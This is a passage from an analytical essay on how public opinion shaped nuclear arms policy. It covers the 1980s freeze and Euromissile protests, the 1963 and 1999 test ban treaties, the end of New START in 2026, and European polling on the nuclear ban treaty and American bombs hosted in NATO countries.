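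The attacks may have hurt the movement's reputation. A Time poll after the 1982 ballots found that 32 percent of Americans saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive, down from 38 percent in June, while 54 percent thought it was mostly people who had often protested before. Support for the freeze itself held up, so many people evidently liked the proposal more than they liked its campaigners.

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its second freeze debate, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles. Two weeks after calling the Soviet Union an evil empire, he spoke of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." Santese reads the speech partly as an attempt to take over the movement's language and some of its supporters. The evidence for this is circumstantial and consists of the timing, the change of tone and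 the fit with the group's 1982 guidelines. The announcement also surprised some of Reagan's own advisers, which would be unusual if it came from a coordinated communications plan.

Whatever Reagan intended, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) gave people afraid of nuclear war something else to support. Campaigners found it hard to organise protests against a research project. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984, and pollsters turned to SDI. News coverage of the freeze movement had already fallen sharply after 1983, and by the late 1980s the movement had dropped out of public view.

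In 1984 the Democratic platform included a freeze, and the party's presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported it. Reagan won 59 percent of the vote and 49 states. If 72 percent of voters favoured a freeze, as in the 1983 polling, at least 31 percent both favoured it and voted for Reagan (72 plus 59, minus 100), which would be more than half of his voters. Low salience, meaning that few people based their vote on the issue, explains this well, though some of these voters may have thought that Reagan was already dealing with the problem.

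### The missiles in Western Europe

European governments faced larger protests over a decision they had already made. In December 1979 the NATO allies agreed to deploy 572 new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory, while seeking an agreement with Moscow to limit such weapons. They called this the double-track decision. The planned deployment consisted of 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles (Congressional Research Service, 1983). The allies were responding to the SS-20, a Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe.

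Time's *Nuclear foes would change the course of Europe* reports that Britain agreed to take 160 cruise missiles and Italy 112, while Belgium and the Netherlands tentatively accepted 48 each. That left 96 cruise missiles and all the Pershing IIs for West Germany. Polls in the five countries found opposition ranging from 39 percent in West Germany, where 29 percent were in favour, to 68 percent in the Netherlands, according to Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability*.

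In Britain, 54 percent opposed basing cruise missiles in the country in January 1983 and 36 percent supported it. Ipsos' *Cruise missiles* shows the two sides almost level in May, shortly before Margaret Thatcher won re-election, but that poll asked people to agree or disagree with a statement against the missiles, so the format may explain part of the change. In two later polls with identical wording, opposition rose from 44 percent in September to 50 percent at the start of November, just before the first missiles arrived. The public also rejected the main alternative. Ipsos' *Grenada, Lebanon and Nuclear Weapons*, from October 1983, shows that 73 percent opposed giving up all British nuclear weapons while other countries kept theirs, and the opposition Labour Party had just fought an election on a non-nuclear defence policy. Voters who disliked cruise missiles but wanted to keep British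 nuclear weapons had no obvious party to support.

West German answers depended even more on the question. The results below come from Rattinger, in *The Federal Republic of Germany*.

| Date | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | How should the West proceed? | 67% negotiate without deploying, 25% negotiate while arming, 6% deploy without negotiating |
| May 1983 | Should there be no new missiles in West Germany, whatever the East does? | 50% agreed |
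| June 1983 | New missiles in your own area? | 79% opposed |
| July 1983 | What if talks produce no agreement by autumn? | 76% keep talking without deploying, 20% keep talking and deploy, 3% stop talking and deploy |
| August 1983 | Is the double-track decision a good one? | 49% yes, 23% no |
| August 1983 | Deploy Pershing IIs if SS-20s still target Western Europe? | 37% for, 40% against |
| August 1983 | Deploy the missiles or leave NATO? | 46% deploy, 22% leave |

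Either side could cite a majority or a plurality. People favored negotiating and deploying when a pollster offered the two as a package, but chose negotiation alone when they could separate them. The July question assumed that talks would continue, and Rattinger was sure that the answers would have been very different if the talks had broken down. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks that November, when deployment began.

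Rattinger thought that most people had given the subject little attention. In May 1981 only 9 percent could correctly describe NATO's double-track decision. When West Germans named the country's main problems in February 1982, economic issues made up 54 percent of the answers and keeping the peace 9 percent. Missiles were still prominent in the March 1983 election, which some called the "missile campaign." Helmut Kohl, the conservative chancellor, won after promising to carry out the decision.

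More than a million West Germans protested that autumn (Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues, *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*), but deployment went ahead on schedule. Kohl and Thatcher, like Reagan, had won elections while polls found large numbers against them on this issue. The inertia that had defeated the freeze also favored the missiles in Europe, because the allies had made their promise in 1979 and a government that did nothing new would end up hosting them. The Netherlands, where opposition was highest, put off its final decision until 1985 and never received its share.

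### Similar publics, different institutions

In *Public Opinion, Domestic Structure, and Foreign Policy in Liberal Democracies*, the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen asked why countries with fairly similar public attitudes followed different policies towards Moscow in the 1980s. He compared the United States, France, West Germany and Japan by how centralised their governments were, how divided and well organised their societies were, and who controlled the links between government and society. He expected opinion to matter most in the open, fragmented American system and least in France, where the president dominates foreign policy.

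The French and American cases fit this pattern. The French public favoured arms control about as much as its neighbours did, yet no mass movement formed and François Mitterrand took a harder line on Moscow than his predecessors. France was also not due to host any of the new missiles, so its citizens had less reason to protest. In the United States, the freeze campaign reached Congress within two years. According to Risse-Kappen, the pressure strengthened pragmatists in the State Department against hardliners in the Pentagon, and Reagan had taken a more conciliatory position by 1984.

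The same openness made American gains easy to lose. A movement could quickly find allies in Congress, but it had no strong party organisation to turn its demands into a lasting position. Reagan could reduce the pressure by changing his tone. West German protesters, by contrast, failed to stop the missiles but gained support from political parties. The Greens, a new anti-nuclear party, entered parliament in 1983, and by 1984 the Social Democrats had turned against the double-track policy, which their own chancellor had helped to start.

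Risse-Kappen concluded that public opinion works mainly by strengthening one group of politicians and officials against another. He also thought that salience mattered little once a clear majority existed, because Japanese leaders felt constrained by public opinion even though few voters cared much about foreign policy. But Japanese voters mostly wanted to keep existing limits on the military, while the freeze majority wanted a change. The comparison covers only four countries and one decade, so it can't separate the effect of institutions from the other differences between France and the United States.

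### Did the protests work later?

In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished the American missiles in Europe and the SS-20s. Wittner counts this as a delayed victory for the protesters. In a 1998 book on protest and arms control, the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argues that movements like the freeze helped push American presidents into negotiations.

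Their best evidence is where the treaty's central idea came from. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, a plan known as the zero option. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* shows that several officials supported it because they expected Moscow to refuse, which would let deployment go ahead. But they also wanted an answer to the protests. Reagan wrote that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe," and McFarlane called it "key to dealing with that popular, street-level criticism." A State Department official told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from her movement's banners. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted essentially the same offer.

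Other historians credit Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985. The dates support part of each account. Reagan changed his rhetoric in 1982, proposed talks on long-range weapons the same year, and had softened his position by 1984. Nuclear talks resumed in early 1985. Gorbachev came to power too late to have caused any of this. But the earlier talks had produced no agreement, and the treaty came only after the Soviet side changed its position.

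Wittner replies that the movement influenced Gorbachev as well. Gorbachev often met Western campaigners, and said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. He may have meant it, but he was also trying to win over Western publics, and praising their peace movements was an easy way to do that.

Other historians, including Paul Lettow, emphasise Reagan's long-standing wish to abolish nuclear weapons. A remark he made in the autumn of 1983 can support either their view or the view that protest moved him. He told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that he felt political pressure, but the proposal, which horrified Shultz, went far beyond what that pressure required. Protest may have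 determined when Reagan acted on a belief he already held.

Supporters of deployment can also claim credit for the treaty. They had argued that Moscow would bargain only if NATO had missiles to trade, and both sides eventually gave theirs up. Nobody can know what would have happened without the missiles or without the marches, so the treaty doesn't show which mattered more.

The clearest case of a government yielding to public opinion came in West Germany in 1987. Besides the new American missiles, the country had 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles of its own, for which the United States held the warheads. In June, Kohl's government still insisted that the superpower talks should not cover them. On 26 August, Kohl announced that he would give them up if the United States and the Soviet Union concluded their treaty and carried it out. Gassert argues in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and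 the Popular Dynamics of Peace* that Kohl was giving in to voters more than to foreign governments.

In September 1983, 53 percent of West Germans said they felt threatened by the East. By September 1987, 63 percent saw no such threat, and 60 percent favoured abolishing intermediate-range missiles. Kohl's party lost heavily in two state elections in spring 1987, one of them in his home state, where the missiles were a major issue. Members of parliament quoted the polls in debate. The case comes close to meeting Graham's tests for real influence, since policy matched opinion, the timing fits, and politicians knew what the public thought.

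Kohl also acted because his allies no longer wanted to defend the missiles and because a planned visit by the East German leader depended on the concession. He was giving up very little, since the Pershing IAs were wearing out and would soon have needed modernising or replacing. The peace movement was by then much weaker. Its annual Easter marches drew far smaller crowds, although activists were planning new blockades for that autumn. Gassert believes that the movement's earlier campaign had made the public more willing to accept disarmament once Gorbachev reduced the fear of attack.

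## Test bans and arms limits in Washington, 1963 to 2026

The Senate approved Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in May 1988. In October 1999 it rejected a ban on all nuclear test explosions, although about 70 percent of Americans supported the ban. Similar majorities had wanted a test ban since the 1950s and had won a partial one in 1963. In February 2026 the last limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired, a few weeks after a poll found even wider support for keeping the limits.

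### Fallout and the treaty of 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Most histories of it begin in March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Fallout soon worried families far from the test sites, because strontium-90 settled on pasture, passed into cows' milk and built up in children's bones. In 1957 the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which called on all countries to stop testing at once. In *Looking Back*, Wittner counts the public concern that SANE and similar groups raised as a key reason the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended their tests in 1958.

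Graham doubts that fear of fallout had so much effect. The share of Americans with fairly detailed knowledge of fallout did rise, from 17 percent in 1955 to 56 percent in 1961, the largest increase he found on any nuclear issue. But that year, 61 percent did not think the air held enough radiation to be a present danger. In polls between 1958 and 1963, only about 10 to 20 percent gave fallout as their reason for opposing tests or supporting a ban. Between 1 and 5 percent mentioned testing when asked what the most important problem was, or similar open questions. When interviewers raised testing themselves, an average of 34 percent expressed interest.

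Concern about fallout did produce smaller concessions. After the 1954 test, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would not build bigger hydrogen bombs. He later agreed to scientific studies of fallout and took responsibility for radiation safety away from the Atomic Energy Commission, which also ran the tests. These steps addressed fears about health without limiting the number of tests.

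Support for a ban depended much more on whether the Soviet Union would stop too. In surveys in 1955 and 1956, 80 percent of Americans said the United States should not stop its hydrogen bomb tests, and 15 percent said it should. Interviewers then asked the 80 percent about an agreement under which every country would stop, and 62 percent of them, or about 50 percent of the whole sample, approved. If the 15 percent who wanted to stop anyway would also have accepted an agreement, support for a mutual ban was 65 percent. Across all the polls Graham collected, support averaged 67 percent for a mutual ban and 60 percent for testing in the absence of an agreement.

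Eisenhower seems to have understood this. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent in 1956, called for an end to large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that Moscow would have to agree. Eisenhower, who had confidential State Department polls on the question, attacked the proposal as one-sided. After winning, he moved towards negotiating a mutual ban.

John F. Kennedy inherited the talks, which made little progress until after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Cousins then carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and proposed the June 1963 speech at American University in which Kennedy announced new negotiations. The main obstacle was underground testing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* explains that experts were not sure they could detect underground explosions from abroad. The two governments could not agree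 on how many inspections to allow. A comprehensive ban also lacked support in the Senate, where a private survey in May 1963 found it ten votes short of the two thirds it would need. Kennedy settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow finished it in 12 days.

Kennedy still had to get the treaty through the Senate. He made the case for it on television the day after the negotiators finished and set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban. Cousins planned the committee's campaign with White House officials and congressional leaders, and debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known scientific opponent, on television. Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, lobbied the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The chiefs gave their support in exchange for a promise of more underground testing and a standing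 ability to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* credits Kennedy with winning over "a fearful public and a divided Senate." Graham's polls suggest that the public needed little persuading, since support for a mutual ban had been about as high eight years earlier. By his account, campaigners had finally begun to stress that the ban was mutual, and newly published polls showed senators how popular it was. Twenty-three senators had consistently voted against Kennedy on related issues, so another 11 could have defeated the treaty. Graham thinks the polls convinced possible opponents that a long fight would not benefit them. The chiefs' support gave the same senators another reason to vote yes, and it is hard to say whether that or the polls mattered more.

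Graham also believes that Kennedy could have asked for more. Kennedy gave up on a comprehensive ban before he knew how popular one would be, and several advisers thought he later regretted it. But Khrushchev would still have had to accept more inspections, and Kennedy would still have needed the ten senators he lacked. The treaty that passed ended American tests in the atmosphere, but the weapons laboratories could still test underground for another 29 years.

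### The Senate vote of October 1999

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Bill Clinton signed in 1996, would have closed that gap. Madeleine Albright, his secretary of state, told senators in 1998 that 70 percent of Americans supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate*. Other supporters cited figures as high as 80 percent.

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings until Clinton also submitted agreements on missile defence and climate change. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, by the treaty campaigner Daryl Kimball, blames Clinton as well as Helms. Clinton named no one to coordinate the effort, and his staff were busy with other matters, including NATO expansion, his impeachment and the war over Kosovo.

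In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings and a vote on the treaty. They did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, was collecting pledges to vote no. By Kyl's count, he had 34 by mid-September, enough to defeat it. At the end of the month Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, unexpectedly offered a vote within about a week. The Democrats had been calling for a vote for months and found it hard to refuse. They accepted on 1 October after a few days of negotiation, which left 12 days for hearings, debate and the president's campaign for the treaty. Richard Lugar, one of the Republicans whose support Clinton most needed, admitted that "many senators know little about this treaty", and he voted against it.

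Opponents had serious objections to the treaty itself. It would last indefinitely, and monitors might miss very small explosions. On 7 October the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories told senators that they could not guarantee that American warheads would stay reliable for ever without tests. The next day they wrote that they were confident in the programme that had replaced testing, but opponents were already using their testimony. Like Kennedy, Clinton had the support of senior military leaders, and he had promised six safeguards of his own. But the short timetable left almost no time to negotiate further conditions with doubtful senators.

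By 12 October, 62 senators, 24 of them Republicans, had asked their leaders to postpone the vote. Cancelling it required unanimous consent, and a handful of Republicans refused. One of them, Bob Smith, argued that a delay would let the White House claim to have saved the treaty. A simple majority could still have prevented the vote by defeating Lott's motion to take up the treaty. Every Republican supported the motion, including the four who later voted for the treaty.

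On 13 October, the Senate voted 51 to 48 against the treaty, with one senator voting "present," leaving it 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, this was the first security treaty the Senate had rejected since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier.

The treaty failed to win even a simple majority, so the two-thirds rule did not decide the vote. The rule mattered earlier, when Kyl was collecting pledges against the treaty. Once he had 34, Lott could schedule a vote with little risk of losing. Under a simple-majority rule, Kyl would have needed about 50.

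Only 49 percent of Americans had heard anything about the vote, according to a survey that began two days later, reported in the Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999). Asked about the decision, 47 percent called it a bad thing and 26 percent a good thing. Democrats disapproved by 57 percent to 18, while Republicans split evenly at 37 percent each. Among people who had heard something about the senators' reasons, 35 percent favoured the rejection, compared with 21 percent of everyone else. The debate may have changed some minds, but Republicans had also followed the vote more closely than Democrats, which could explain part of the difference.

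Most people in the same survey said it was very important to hear what the presidential candidates thought about the treaty. Of the issues Pew listed, only health insurance for the uninsured drew clearly more interest. As in the 1950s, people showed far more interest in testing when a pollster raised it than they did otherwise.

### Did any senator pay for the vote?

The treaty's supporters tried to turn voters against its opponents. Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader, predicted that the treaty would be a national issue in 2000, according to the Deseret News' *Demos irate at rejection of test ban treaty* (1999). At a press conference that the Arms Control Association published as *Damage Assessment*, the lobbyist John Isaacs named three Republican senators as possible targets: Olympia Snowe, Spencer Abraham and Conrad Burns. Al Gore made the treaty the subject of the first television advertisement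 of his presidential campaign.

Snowe and Burns won re-election. Abraham lost, as did four other Republicans listed in *2000 United States Senate elections*. All five had voted against the treaty, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record's *Closing Remarks of Debate and Roll Call Vote* (1999). But 51 of the Senate's 55 Republicans had voted against it, so almost any Republican who lost would have been an opponent of the treaty. Charles Robb, a Democrat who had voted for the treaty, also lost.

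The Academic.ru encyclopedia entry *United States Senate elections, 2000* describes four of the five Republican defeats without mentioning the treaty. Abraham faced advertisements about border security, and John Ashcroft lost to an opponent who had died in a plane crash three weeks before election day. The treaty could have changed the result of a race as close as Slade Gorton's, which he lost by about 2,200 votes, but no senator is known to have lost a seat because of it.

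### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the kind carried by long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments extended it in 2021 for five years, the only extension it allowed. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits, according to PBS's *The last U.S.-Russian nuclear pact is about to expire*.

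In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump spoke favourably of the idea but did not formally accept it. "If it expires, it expires," he told the New York Times in an interview published on 8 January 2026 and quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). He said he would make a better agreement and probably include other countries.

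The polling company YouGov began a survey of 1,000 registered voters that same day. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits* reports that 87 percent wanted to accept Russia's offer, including 86 percent of Republicans. On a longer-term agreement, 57 percent wanted further reductions and 34 percent wanted to keep the existing limits, so 91 percent favored a new deal. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which campaigns to reduce nuclear dangers, paid for the poll with another advocacy group, ReThink Media. Even if the questions were worded to favor the proposal, the wording is unlikely to account for a majority this large.

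In the same poll, 54 percent said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured a deal with Russia, and 41 percent said it would make no difference. The first answer was easy to give because the question did not ask people to weigh nuclear limits against anything else they cared about. *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, by Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner, provides a rough check from February 2023. In their survey, 69 percent said they would vote for a candidate who shared their views on nuclear policy, but only 22 percent would give money to one. Just 30 percent felt at least somewhat familiar with American nuclear weapons policy, and 34 percent said they used no source of information about it.

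New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. The administration called for a "modernized" treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. *Washington Seeks New Path On Nuclear Arms* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, as arguing that a treaty "with only one nuclear power" no longer suited a country facing several. Two Senate committees held hearings in the two months before expiry, but they could not extend the treaty.

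The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reports that more than 130 outlets cited the association's own experts in the week to 6 February. That suggests wide coverage of the treaty's end but does not show how many people noticed. Half the public had missed the 1999 vote, even though it also made national news.

A few months earlier, in October 2025, Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. Days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests then planned would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States had observed a moratorium on explosive tests since 1992, and Clinton had kept it after the Senate rejected the treaty. Supporters of a ban therefore had the policy they wanted for decades without a ratified treaty.

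The legal position is less clear. Albright argued in 1999 that the United States, having signed the treaty, still had to respect its purpose. Lott and Helms replied that the Senate's vote had ended any such obligation. If they were right, a president who wants to resume testing faces one fewer legal obstacle.

### Why only the 1963 treaty succeeded

Graham's scale gets the order of these cases backwards. The smallest of the three majorities won, and the largest lost.

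| Proposal | Support | Graham's term | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual test ban, 1955 to 1963 | 67% on average | Consensus | It prevails over bureaucratic opposition | A partial ban, after eight years |
| Comprehensive ban, 1998 to 1999 | 70 to 80% | Preponderant or virtually unanimous | The government acts and opponents avoid a challenge | The Senate rejects it |
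| One-year offer on New START limits, 2026 | 87% | Virtually unanimous | It sweeps opposition aside | The limits expire |

The one success is weak support for the scale, since Graham built the scale partly from that case. The size of the majority can't explain the timing either, because support was about as high in 1955 as in 1963. The result for 1999 also depends on which poll is used. The 47 percent who disapproved of the Senate's decision would count only as a plurality.

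Public support for the treaty may still have led Lott to keep the 1999 debate short. Isaacs thought a longer debate would have let Clinton rouse the public, and Lott allowed less than two weeks.

Public attention separates the cases better than the size of the majority does. More than 70 percent of Americans knew about the test ban talks in 1963, and by December a majority knew the treaty in some detail. Few had ever named testing as a leading problem, but in two surveys during the Cuban missile crisis, 59 and 43 percent named Cuba or the danger of war. Graham found little sign that the crisis changed opinion on a test ban. But the crisis did frighten the public and push Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate, so war may have been the main public concern that helped the treaty, and fallout a smaller one.

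Presidential leadership also mattered, though Clinton wanted his treaty and lost. Kennedy worked out what the Senate would accept before he finished negotiating, while Clinton began his main effort after he had lost most of the votes he needed. Kennedy also had an easier Senate, although several powerful Democrats were sceptical of a comprehensive ban. Democrats held about two thirds of the seats in 1963, but only 45 seats when Clinton's treaty came to a vote.

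Isaacs pointed out that Republican presidents have usually found it easier than Democrats to win two thirds of the Senate for arms control, as Reagan did with 93 votes for the INF Treaty. Clinton needed more than four years to win approval for the chemical weapons ban his Republican predecessor had negotiated. This advantage matters only when a Republican president wants the treaty, and in 2026 Trump preferred to let New START expire.

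The two-thirds rule limited what Kennedy could negotiate and helped Kyl block Clinton, but it can't explain why Trump did not accept Putin's offer. Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan had both observed SALT II's limits without ratification, and Trump could have kept New START's limits for a year in the same way. Status quo bias did not protect New START's limits, because they had an end date and their opponents did not need to win a vote to end them. Senators also did not have to cast an unpopular vote on Putin's offer.

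## The nuclear ban treaty and American bombs in Europe

In July 2017, while New START was still in force, 122 countries adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which goes much further than a test ban or a limit on warheads. It forbids its members to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021. By the time its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, 75 countries had joined and another 26 had signed, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together these 101 countries are a majority of the world's countries, but none of them has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. The conference ended with a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence," as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports.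 NATO relies on deterrence, the idea that the threat of nuclear retaliation prevents attacks.

Several NATO members would also have to send home the American bombs they host if they joined the ban treaty. Under an arrangement called nuclear sharing, the United States keeps B61 bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard the bombs in peacetime, and most of the host countries train their own pilots to drop them if the American president authorises it. DW's *Germany debates issue of nuclear weapons* (2025) puts the number in Germany at about 20, all at the Büchel air base. The INF Treaty removed the missiles that Europeans had marched against in 1983, but it did not cover bombs carried by aircraft. The ban treaty forbids its members to let another country station any nuclear weapons on their territory, including these bombs.

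### What the polls asked

Most European polls on the treaty come from groups that support it. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) hired YouGov to survey Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in 2018. In each country, people who wanted the American bombs removed outnumbered those who wanted to keep them by at least two to one, and supporters of signing the treaty outnumbered opponents by at least four to one, according to ICAN's *New poll* (2018). YouGov found majorities for both again in 2019, according to ICAN's *Polls*.

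In late 2020 YouGov asked about 1,000 people in each of six NATO countries whether "your country should join" the nuclear ban treaty. In most of the six, fewer than 10 percent wanted to stay out (ICAN's *NATO poll 2021*, 2021). In the Netherlands, 78 percent favoured joining (*Majority of the Dutch say that The Netherlands must join the Ban*, from the Dutch peace organisation PAX). A coalition of Belgian groups opposed to nuclear weapons commissioned a separate survey of 1,006 people, and two thirds wanted Belgium to sign (The Brussels Times' *Two thirds of Belgians in favour of signing treaty banning nuclear weapons*).

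ICAN's sponsorship probably doesn't explain these majorities, because academics have found them too. For *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries in June 2023. They described the treaty as one that "seeks to ban all nuclear weapons worldwide" and asked whether people supported or opposed it. Support ranged from about 68 to 85 percent across the countries, which included Belgium, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States. It differed little between countries with an American nuclear guarantee, where it averaged about 75 percent, and non-nuclear countries without one, where it averaged 77 percent.

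But a person can support a worldwide ban without wanting their own country to go first. In September 2020, a few months before YouGov's Dutch poll, the Dutch company Kieskompas asked 1,603 adults to rate five positions separately. Of these adults, 59 percent supported joining the treaty only when all the nuclear-weapon states joined, 49 percent supported joining only with other European NATO members, and 48 percent supported joining regardless of what allies did. Only 13 percent thought the Netherlands should never join. Since 59 and 48 add up to 107, at least 7 percent agreed both that the country should wait for the nuclear powers and that it should not. Many of them may never have thought about the choice.

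The Dutch results resemble the American ones from the 1950s, when most people wanted a mutual test ban and far fewer wanted to stop testing alone. ICAN disputes this reading and reports that large majorities in its own poll still wanted to join the treaty even if their country would be the first in NATO to do so and would face American pressure. The two results may differ because Kieskompas offered people other ways to join, while a yes-or-no question only lets them choose between going first and staying out.

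People who supported the ban in the 24-country survey often also supported nuclear threats. In every country where Sukin and colleagues asked, a majority would approve of the United States using nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on one of its allies. Across the whole sample, 53 percent would approve even if the attacker had used only conventional weapons. The treaty forbids nuclear use in both cases. Sukin and colleagues conclude that most people in every country hold some views that favour disarmament and some that favour deterrence. Their test is easy to meet, since a person only has to approve of one item on each of two three-item lists, but the typical person went further. Veterans and people with graduate degrees gave similarly mixed answers.

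These combinations can be rational. Someone might want every country to disarm eventually and want American protection until then. The Dutch government holds roughly that position. Pollsters who ask only about the eventual goal will find a majority against the government, even if many in that majority accept its current policy.

### Why the governments refused

The Netherlands came closest to responding to the public. In 2015 Dutch campaigners collected more than 45,000 signatures for a parliamentary debate on a national ban. Parliament later demanded that the government join the treaty negotiations, which it did despite pressure from other NATO members. It was the only NATO government at the talks and the only participant to vote against the treaty.

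Dutch officials gave three reasons for the vote: the treaty's obligations were incompatible with NATO membership, its rules for checking compliance were too weak, and it could undermine the older Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. ICAN rejects all three. Lennane and Wright (2021), in *Why NATO Members Should Join the UN Ban on Nuclear Weapons*, argue that NATO's founding treaty never mentions nuclear weapons and that no legal obligation prevents a member from joining the ban. They add that allies have often signed bans on weapons that other allies still use.

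Lennane and Wright may be right about the law, but a host country that joined the treaty would still have to expel its allies' bombs. They also complain that NATO governments increasingly treat support for nuclear weapons as a test of loyalty. The German government refused to sign. In 2019 its Conservative and Social Democratic members both opposed the ban while calling for nuclear disarmament at the United Nations. Japan and the United States have also stayed out. Japan depends on American nuclear protection, and the American government has campaigned against the treaty since 2017.

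Party politics made it easier for the Dutch government to refuse to join. Among people who voted for the four governing parties, 67 percent opposed joining without the country's allies. Support for doing so was concentrated among voters of left-wing opposition parties and people aged 30 or under. So although the cabinet ignored the 78 percent in ICAN's poll, it agreed with most of its own voters on the decision it faced, which was whether to join without its allies.

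### Germany asks for the bombs to go

After the election of September 2009, Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the Free Democrats, whose leader, Guido Westerwelle, became foreign minister. Their agreement promised to press NATO and the United States to remove the remaining nuclear weapons from Germany. In March 2010 the German parliament endorsed the same goal with votes from both government and opposition parties.

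The proposal had therefore reached the government's agenda, which many popular ideas never do, and parliament agreed with it. But the coalition had promised only to seek its allies' consent, and NATO decides by consensus. Members in eastern Europe, closer to Russia, wanted the bombs to stay. In November 2010 the allies adopted a new strategy in which they called NATO a "nuclear alliance." In May 2012, after a further review, they concluded that NATO's existing nuclear forces were adequate, and the bombs stayed in Germany.

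Industry influence and low salience explain little of this failure. Germany's commitment to its alliance explains more, although Germany could have ended its own part in nuclear sharing. Greece stopped hosting American bombs in 2001 and remained in NATO. A German government that cared enough could have accepted a quarrel with its allies. Low salience may help explain why none did, since few voters were likely to punish a chancellor for leaving a small number of bombs where they had been for decades.

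German opinion favoured withdrawing the bombs until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In a 2019 YouGov poll, 59 percent of Germans wanted them removed and 18 percent were clearly against removal. By June 2022, a majority for the first time favoured keeping them. Neuber (2022) reports an Infratest dimap poll for the public television programme Panorama in which 52 percent wanted the bombs to stay and 39 percent wanted them removed.

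Support for withdrawal fell by 20 points between these polls, but different companies ran them and probably didn't ask identical questions. The 2022 majority also combines the 40 percent who wanted the bombs to stay as they were with the 12 percent who wanted more or newer ones. Almost exactly as many people wanted the bombs gone as wanted them left as they were. Even so, wording alone is unlikely to explain a change this large within three years, in the expected direction and soon after a major war began.

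German leaders changed their message at about the same time, which makes the cause harder to identify. Prominent Social Democrats and Greens had questioned nuclear sharing before the 2021 election. Both parties then joined the new government, which announced in March 2022 that it would buy American F-35 aircraft, partly to carry the bombs. Some left-leaning voters may have changed their minds because of the invasion, and others because their party's leaders had stopped objecting.

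Public opinion can't have caused the decision to keep the bombs. In their coalition agreement of late 2021, written before the invasion, the governing parties had already provided for new aircraft and assumed that nuclear sharing would continue. Policy matched majority opinion in June 2022 because opinion had shifted, not because the government had responded to it.

The majority for keeping the bombs doesn't seem to have lasted. In a later YouGov survey, taken during Donald Trump's second term, between 19 and 29 percent of people in several western European countries, including Germany and Italy, which already host American nuclear weapons, approved of having them stationed there. YouGov asked about approval, whereas Infratest dimap offered a choice between keeping and removing bombs already in place, but even 29 percent is far below the earlier 52 percent.

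The most likely reason is distrust of the United States. *Turning point* (Urbancik, 2026) reports that German trust in the United States as a NATO ally had fallen sharply. Most Germans wanted Europe to have its own nuclear protection, according to Defense News' *Most Germans want Europe to have its own nuclear umbrella, poll finds* (2025). Support for a common European army also rose, from 49 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in March 2025, so Germans had not become pacifists. Some who now reject American bombs may want French or British ones instead.

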